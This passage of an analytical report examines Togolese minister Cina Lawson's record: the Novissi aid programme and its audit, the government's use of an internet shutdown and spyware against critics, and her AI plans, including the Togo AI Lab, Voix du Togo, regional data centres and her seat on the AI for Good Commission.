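The villagers could be relaxed about the government because they saw it as distant and expected it to help, but its critics have had a different experience. In September 2017, during large protests against Gnassingbé's rule, the authorities cut off internet access. Amnesty International's Togolese branch and other claimants sued the state in the ECOWAS Court of Justice, a regional court for West Africa, which ruled in June 2020 that the shutdown had violated their freedom of expression and had no basis in national law.

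In August 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Pegasus spyware had been used against four Togolese people in 2019: a Catholic bishop, a priest and two members of the opposition. Pegasus can take over a phone and read its contents. Its Israeli maker, NSO Group, says it sells only to governments. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that someone had also tried to infect a Togolese activist's phone shortly before the 2020 presidential election, using different spyware that Amnesty linked to an Indian company.

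Pressure on critics continued. *Action diplomatique française et situation politique au Togo*, a written question from Pic, a member of parliament, to the French foreign minister, describes the violent repression of protests in Lomé in June 2025.

Lawson was minister for the digital economy during the shutdown and the Pegasus attacks. These findings are about the state and do not show that she ordered or approved either. It is not clear that she has ever answered them in public.

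There is also no evidence that anyone misused Novissi's data. Pegasus breaks into one phone at a time, and a government that has it would gain little from an aid programme's poverty scores. The underlying phone records are more sensitive because they show whom each subscriber contacted and through which mast. The researchers used them to infer where about five million people lived, and they could also help to show who had been near a protest. The operators already held these records, but Novissi set a precedent when both companies shared records covering almost the whole network in an emergency, with no working regulator to check what happened to them afterwards.

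An organisation may collect data for a good purpose and later use it for another, a danger privacy scholars call "function creep". After the shutdown and the spyware, a promise of good intentions is not enough to prevent this. The legal time limits that Kahn and colleagues recommend would help, but only if a regulator is willing to enforce them against the state.

Distrust could also affect who applies for aid. Kahn and colleagues note that support for the government in Togo tends to vary with ethnicity and geography. If the government's opponents are less willing to enter their details into a state system, some regions and ethnic groups will lose more aid than others. The fairness checks in the *Nature* paper would not detect this, because they tested how the model ranked people, not who was willing to register.

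### The audit of Covid spending

The Court of Accounts, which audits Togo's public spending, published a report on the national Covid-19 fund on 1 February 2023. It covered 2020, when the fund spent about 108 billion CFA francs (€165 million). According to Africanews, the auditors found payments with no direct link to the pandemic, and found that the commerce ministry had spent €13 million on rice without any trace of an order. They also found that some cash transfers had gone to ineligible people.

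The most detailed list of findings about Novissi comes from a hostile source, NK (2026), in *Togo / Le programme Novissi vanté en Corée du Sud*, an opinion article on the Togolese site Icilome. According to this article, the auditors found that:

- transfers to the two mobile operators had not followed the decree that governed them;
- the ministry had not accounted for the money as the decree required;
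- some payments had no legal basis;
- Lawson had not followed up the court's letters to her.

These points concern Lawson because, according to Gay's description of the decree, her ministry requested the money and had to produce statements of expenditure. The finance ministry processed the request, and the treasury paid the operators, which passed the money on to recipients and then had to report to the finance ministry.

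Some of the payments "without a legal basis" may have gone out before the rules existed. Payments began in April 2020, but the decree that established the programme dates from 18 May, and the NK article dates the accounting decree to 2 July. By June the programme had paid out about 11.3 billion CFA francs (€17 million). Paying early would be understandable in an emergency, but it would not excuse missing accounts or unanswered letters months later.

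These dates also suggest that the audit has little bearing on machine learning. The lockdown round, which selected people by location and occupation, cost 11.4 billion CFA francs, nearly all of the 11.7 billion reported for Novissi in the government's budget summary for citizens. The machine-learning round began in November 2020, so its first payments fell within the audited year, but GiveDirectly financed and distributed them. The auditors' criticisms therefore almost certainly concern the ministry's accounting and its application of the earlier rules, not the algorithm's selection of recipients.

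The government replied on 9 February 2023 that the spending was "compliant, regular and sincere". According to Africanews, it said that the court had not established any embezzlement or fraud, and that extreme urgency could explain why some spending was ineligible. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of theft but a poor one to the charge of bad record-keeping, because without proper records an auditor may be unable to establish or rule out fraud.

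Critics were not satisfied, and eleven movements and associations called for a judicial inquiry. The opposition politician Nathaniel Olympio put the irregular sums at 39.4 billion CFA francs (about €60 million), or 21% of the fund, according to Global Voices' *Reports on COVID fund management show scale of corruption in Africa* (2023). That figure covers the whole fund, not just Novissi.

Gay gives a more favourable view of Novissi's openness. The programme's own website published its rules, the number of recipients and the total payments after each round. But the government's report on carrying out the 2020 budget mentioned Novissi only in passing and gave no figures. The programme's public information seems to have been better than its formal accounts, which outsiders would need to check the spending. Gay also argues that the social affairs ministry would have been a better place for the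 programme, because citizens could then have seen all social spending together.

According to the NK article, Lawson later defended herself before the National Assembly but convinced few people. The article gives neither the date nor her arguments. African Insider reported that Abass Kaboua, a politician from another party, had expected the minister responsible for the rice purchase to face the Assembly when it resumed in March 2023, so Lawson may have appeared around then. Without a record of what she said, the government's statement remains the fullest reply to the audit.

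The article responds to a speech Lawson gave on 21 October 2026 at an international summit on AI and digital technology in Seoul, where she presented Novissi as one of four Togolese experiences. Published on 2 November, the article calls the programme an unpunished scandal and objects to anyone presenting it abroad as a model. It also quotes Lawson's earlier claim that Novissi received 11 million registration attempts on its first day, while the *Nature* paper gives 4.4 million.

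The article treats Novissi as a single programme and does not mention that GiveDirectly paid for the machine-learning round. An accounting failure in the spring of 2020 does not show whether phone records can identify poor people. But it somewhat weakens Lawson's presentation of the whole of Novissi as a success, because the round the auditors criticised was also the one that reached the most people.

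## What does Lawson want from AI, and who does she think should govern it?

Lawson often cites Novissi when she talks about AI, but she wants to use AI for more than choosing who gets aid. In Togo, she wants ministries to use it for planning and people to use it to deal with the state in their own languages. She also wants West African states to share expensive computing equipment and agree on rules for data, because she thinks small countries have little influence on their own.

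### Crop forecasts and the Togo AI Lab

Lawson's fullest account of what she wants from AI at home is an opinion article for Project Syndicate, *The AI revolution is at home in Africa*. In it, Lawson (2024) warned that low- and middle-income countries were likely to capture just 10% of the economic growth that AI generates, but she gave no source for the figure. The low- and middle-income category included China at the time and covers more than four-fifths of the world's people, so the figure's meaning depends heavily on which countries and which forecast she had in mind. Her broader point, that AI is of little use to people without reliable electricity and an internet connection, doesn't depend on the figure.

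Lawson's main example of a possible gain from AI is in farming, which she said employs two-thirds of Togo's population and produces 40% of its GDP. A tool called Mosaiks turns each satellite image into a set of numbers that describe its visual patterns. Analysts match those numbers with known harvests in some places and use the relationship to estimate harvests elsewhere. A government that expects a poor harvest can then plan support for farmers in advance. Processing the images is the demanding step, but analysts need to do it only once because they can reuse the numbers to study electrification or deforestation. Lawson called this versatility the technology's real strength.

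Lawson wrote that Togolese policymakers "can forecast crop yields" with these tools, but the claim was premature. Eighteen months later, specialists were still developing models to forecast maize and sorghum harvests, according to the Fund for Innovation in Development's *Inside the Togo AI Lab* (2026).

Those specialists work at the Togo AI Lab, which is the new name of the Togo Data Lab in Lawson's article. When she wrote the article, her ministry had just launched the lab with the Center for Effective Global Action at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley researchers had also helped design Novissi's selection method. The lab still used its old name when it held a conference in February 2026 (Edoh, 2026, *Togo Hosts Inaugural Data Infrastructure for Development Conference*), but it had the new one by June. The ministry still leads the lab, and Berkeley is still its partner.

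Lawson wanted the lab to give Togo its own data scientists, which it had lacked during the pandemic. By mid-2026 the lab had a team of about forty. In just over a year the team had trained more than 1,500 people and helped twenty ministries use data, according to the Fund for Innovation in Development. It also helped choose the site of a hospital in northern Togo by comparing population density, existing facilities, travel distances and poverty. In October 2026 a delegation visited Germany, Luxembourg and Belgium to study AI and data governance, and met with the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to TechReviewAfrica's *Togo AI Lab studies European best practices* (2026).

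The Fund pays for part of this work. Its figures measure activity, so they can't show whether ministries now make better decisions. The hospital is the most convincing example, although comparing maps of need in this way takes little or no AI.

### Voix du Togo

Many Togolese speak Ewe, Kabiye, Moba or another local language at home, but the state's digital services work mainly in French, so moving procedures online can shut out people who don't read it. Lawson's ministry started Voix du Togo ("Voices of Togo") to prevent that, according to AfriqueITNews' *Le Togo lance « Voix du Togo » pour entraîner l'IA* (2026).

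The project became public in July 2026 at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. The Togo AI Lab is working with Zindi, an African platform that runs AI competitions, and Umbaji, a Togolese technology company. They want at least 50 hours of checked speech recordings and 6,000 pairs of translated sentences for each of 50 national languages, allAfrica reported. Entrants in four open competitions, with $40,000 in prizes, will then build open-source models that turn speech into text, text into speech, or translate.

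Lawson called language models "essential public infrastructure" for the digital age. The phrase puts them alongside roads and the biometric ID as things the state should provide because companies may not. The argument is a good one for a language like Moba, which has too few speakers to attract much commercial investment. She also wants the tools to be "sovereign, safe and inclusive", and open-source models fit her long-standing wish to avoid depending on one supplier.

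The pilot, supported by the United Nations Development Programme, began in October 2026 with Ewe, Kabiye and Moba. Contributors sign up with a phone number and earn money by reading texts aloud, transcribing recordings, translating sentences and checking one another's work. Linguists and local communities then validate the results. Field agents will collect contributions where phones and internet access are scarce, allAfrica reported.

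The targets for the three pilot languages look achievable. AfriqueITNews reports 500 speakers, who would each need to record 18 minutes, or less if there are 500 for each language.

The other 47 languages will be much harder. The most detailed timetable comes from sponsored content, allAfrica's *De Lomé à Séoul, un mois d'octobre décisif pour le numérique togolais* (2026). It describes a three-year programme whose first phase lasts seven months, including one for the pilot. That would leave six months for 47 languages. In *Eyaa-Tom 26, Yodi-Mantissa and Lom Bench*, Justin, Essuman and colleagues added 30.9 hours of new recordings across 10 Togolese languages, or about three hours per language. The ministry wants sixteen times as much per language, in five times as many languages. It will probably need most of the three years, and some of the languages have no alphabet, so somebody must first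 settle how to spell them.

### Seoul, and what is running so far

Lawson took Voix du Togo to Seoul, where the World Bank and the South Korean government held a global AI summit from 19 to 22 October 2026. The summit focused mainly on employment, since 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age within 10 to 15 years. According to allAfrica, Togo brought four projects: Novissi, Voix du Togo, a national AI training programme, and a World Bank-supported project to connect schools, health facilities and local government offices to the internet.

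The sponsored article presents these projects as a "Togolese method", in which the state connects people, uses data, trains workers and then adapts AI to local needs. That article is publicity, and the other account of her programme comes from the state news site Togonews. Neither quotes her. Critics objected to her use of Novissi as a model, as the previous section described.

Little of what Lawson has promised is in everyday use, though the AI Lab is operating and the collection of voice recordings has started. allAfrica reported in October 2026 that Togo's national digital observatory also offers an AI assistant that answers plain-language questions about its statistics, such as how many people use the internet. The assistant is useful to researchers and officials, but it isn't really a service for the farmers Lawson often has in mind.

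The training programme began in June 2025 with a pilot for 1,500 students at the University of Lomé. The government wants to teach AI, coding and English to 50,000 students a year. Lawson called the programme "a strategic investment in Togo's technological sovereignty", according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *Togo rolls out program to train 50,000 students a year* (2025). Its partner, however, is an American start-up, Kira Learning.

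Other plans exist only as announcements. Lawson said in November 2025 that Togo would deploy an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, in its schools, but no report of a launch was found. In an article a year earlier, she had imagined AI tutors that handled administrative work and left teachers free to teach, so she may have meant something similar. Togonews describes Voix du Togo as part of a national AI strategy that aims to include more people through services in local languages, but no published text of the strategy was found either. Without that text, it is hard to tell which of these projects have a budget, or who is responsible if they go wrong.

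### One data centre for several states

Lawson announced the school agent at a regional summit in Cotonou, Benin, on 17 and 18 November 2025. She spoke on a panel about AI capacity with Nigeria's digital minister, Bosun Tijani, according to the programme in the World Bank's *High Level Summit on Digital Transformation in Western and Central Africa* (2025). She argued mainly about cost, saying that "No country will fund an AI data center alone" and calling for a shared regional cluster (Dossavi, 2025, *Togo Outlines AI Strategy Centered on Education and Regional Data Governance*).

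Togo already has an ordinary data centre in Lomé. The state company that runs it agreed in May 2026 to launch private cloud services there with a partner, according to Togo First's *Togo's SIN, ST DIGITAL to launch private cloud services* (2026). Such a centre can store government records and run websites. Training large AI models takes specialised chips in much greater numbers, and much more electricity to run and cool them.

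Her claim about cost is plausible for a country of Togo's size, but Dossavi's report contains no figures. Whether Togo needs a regional cluster also depends on what it wants to do. Speech models for Ewe or Kabiye need far less computing power than a general chatbot, so Togo could do much of what she has proposed at home.

Lawson also said that Togo planned to digitise all its ministries within eighteen months, which would produce large amounts of data, and that West Africa had no common standard for sharing it. She wanted a clear framework that would allow both innovation and "digital sovereignty", but these aims can conflict. If Togo's records sit in a shared centre in another country, that country's courts and police may be able to demand access to them. Common rules would have to settle who has final authority over the records, which Dossavi's report of her remarks does not cover.

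The digital ministers ended the summit by adopting the Cotonou Declaration, and African Wireless Communications' *African countries commit to halving internet costs by 2028* (2025) lists Togo among the countries that did so. According to the text in the World Bank's *Regional Summit on Digital Transformation in Western and Central Africa* (2025), the ministers agreed on these results by 2028:

- regional data centres will host at least 40% of critical government data;
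- three regional centres of excellence in AI will be fully operational;
- at least ten countries will run AI programmes in priority sectors;
- member states will adopt harmonised frameworks for cybersecurity, data governance and AI.

The ministers promised common rules and more regional computing power, but the declaration contains no plan for the single shared AI data centre Lawson had asked for. Governments will review progress every year, but a country that falls behind faces no penalty. Much of the money is supposed to come from a financing facility that the ministers "will work to establish".

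A year later, Lawson turned to a smaller partnership. She and Tijani signed a memorandum for two linked data-centre parks, one in Togo and one in Nigeria, according to *Data centers : le Togo et le Nigeria font cause commune*, a 29 November 2026 report on the Togolese government's news site, République Togolaise. A joint company would own the parks, with both states, private firms and investors as shareholders, and other countries could join later. Lawson had already used this joint-venture model for cybersecurity and the Equiano cable.

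The government site gave no cost, location or timetable. However, the two governments have earmarked land beside the Egbin power station in Lagos State for the Nigerian park, according to Telecompaper's *Nigeria and Togo sign MoU to develop interconnected twin data parks*. Building two parks avoids an argument over which country gets the only one, and could let each government keep its most sensitive data at home. But it gives up some of the savings that were Lawson's reason for sharing.

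### How a small country gets heard

Lawson discussed global negotiations with the Global Economic Governance Programme in the Oxford interview of about 2022 or 2023. She was talking about the internet and telecommunications, and did not mention AI. African countries have taken little part in the bodies that govern these fields, and she thought they could change that only by building "critical mass" through organisations such as the African Union. She said that Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya might have enough influence on their own, but that the rest need to unite, or others will make decisions that affect them without their input.

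Lawson said that African countries disagree too much to speak with one voice, and that the larger ones often look after their own interests when they take charge. She proposed that large states consult small ones and represent them too, so that Nigeria, for example, could become "the voice of West Africa".

The plan's weakness is that it relies on the same large states she had just criticised, and she did not explain why they would change. The African Union doesn't solve this, because its members still have to agree, and recent politics in the region has made that harder. The Cotonou Declaration gives regional blocs a central role in harmonising the rules, yet Burkina Faso and Niger adopted it less than ten months after leaving ECOWAS, the West African bloc.

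The data parks may offer a more realistic way for Togo to win a large neighbour's support. Lawson argues that a French-speaking country and an English-speaking one can together attract investors from both worlds, so Togo has something to offer Nigeria. But a shared investment doesn't oblige Nigeria to speak for Togo in a negotiation over AI rules. Togo would need an agreed common position for that, and no statement from Lawson was found on what an African position on AI should contain.

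### A seat on the AI for Good Global Commission

Togo now has its own voice in one global forum through Lawson, a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU convened in 2026. The co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the American software company Salesforce. Other members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*. IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists Lawson as a member, along with other ministers, the heads of UN agencies and the chief executive of Orange, her former employer.

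Kagame's role somewhat weakens her argument that small African states gain influence only through numbers. Rwanda is also small, yet it co-chairs a body on which Nigeria has only an ordinary seat. Individual reputation and diplomacy clearly bring influence too. Lawson's own career is an example, since she also co-chairs a World Economic Forum council on government technology, according to the ITU.

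Lawson's seat on the commission lets her meet powerful people but gives her no authority over them. According to the ITU's *About the Commission*, members meet once a year, examine questions about AI and issue "calls to action". These functions don't allow them to make binding rules, fine a company or require it to share computing power. The commission's three areas of work are trust, access and impact.

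Lawson is most likely to achieve something on access. The ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* lists several subjects for study that closely match her priorities, including a lack of infrastructure, the scarcity of reliable data in many languages, and the concentration of computing power. Axios was also more hopeful about extending AI to people without internet access than about agreement on regulation, on which governments disagree widely.

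The commission drew criticism as soon as it met. In July 2026 more than 45 organisations and experts wrote to the ITU's head about the "apparent absence" of meaningful representation for civil society and academia. Their letter, ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), argues that governments and companies should not shape AI governance alone, and that outsiders too often can comment only after others have set the priorities. It asks for independent members on the commission, a permanent way to contribute to its work, and an explanation of how it relates to other UN AI bodies. ECNL is a European centre for non-profit law, but the signatories also included African groups such as KICTANet, Paradigm Initiative and the Women of Uganda Network.

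The ITU has since announced that new commissioners "are set to join" and will broaden the range of views, but it didn't name them in that notice. The complaint is serious for a body that wants to promote public trust. Lawson, who can speak for Togo's government, can't also represent Togolese people who object to what that government does with their data. I found no statement from her on the letter.

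### The risks Lawson stresses

Most of the dangers Lawson describes come from having too little AI, or from having it on someone else's terms. The warning in her article about the 10% is about exclusion from the economic gains, and Voix du Togo is meant to prevent a similar exclusion within the country. She also worries about infrastructure. According to République Togolaise, the government plans to bring fibre to 2,700 schools and 250 hospitals, and the school agent would depend on such connections.

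Dependence is the hardest of these risks for Togo to reduce, because almost every remedy brings in another foreign partner. Three days before the Seoul summit, Gnassingbé signed an agreement extending Togo's cooperation with the Chinese company Huawei to energy, transport and customs, according to the sponsored allAfrica article. Having several partners makes each one easier to replace but doesn't enable Togo to do the work itself, so the training programme and the AI Lab matter more to Lawson's case than the agreements do.

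The sources found for this report, including her 2024 article, contain no statement by Lawson on the misuse of AI, job losses or loss of control over advanced systems. At the Seoul summit, which was largely about jobs, Togo's contribution was to train young people for new work, which doesn't address what should happen to people whose work disappears. These omissions are weak evidence of what she thinks, because much of the record consists of short news reports that quote only a sentence or two.
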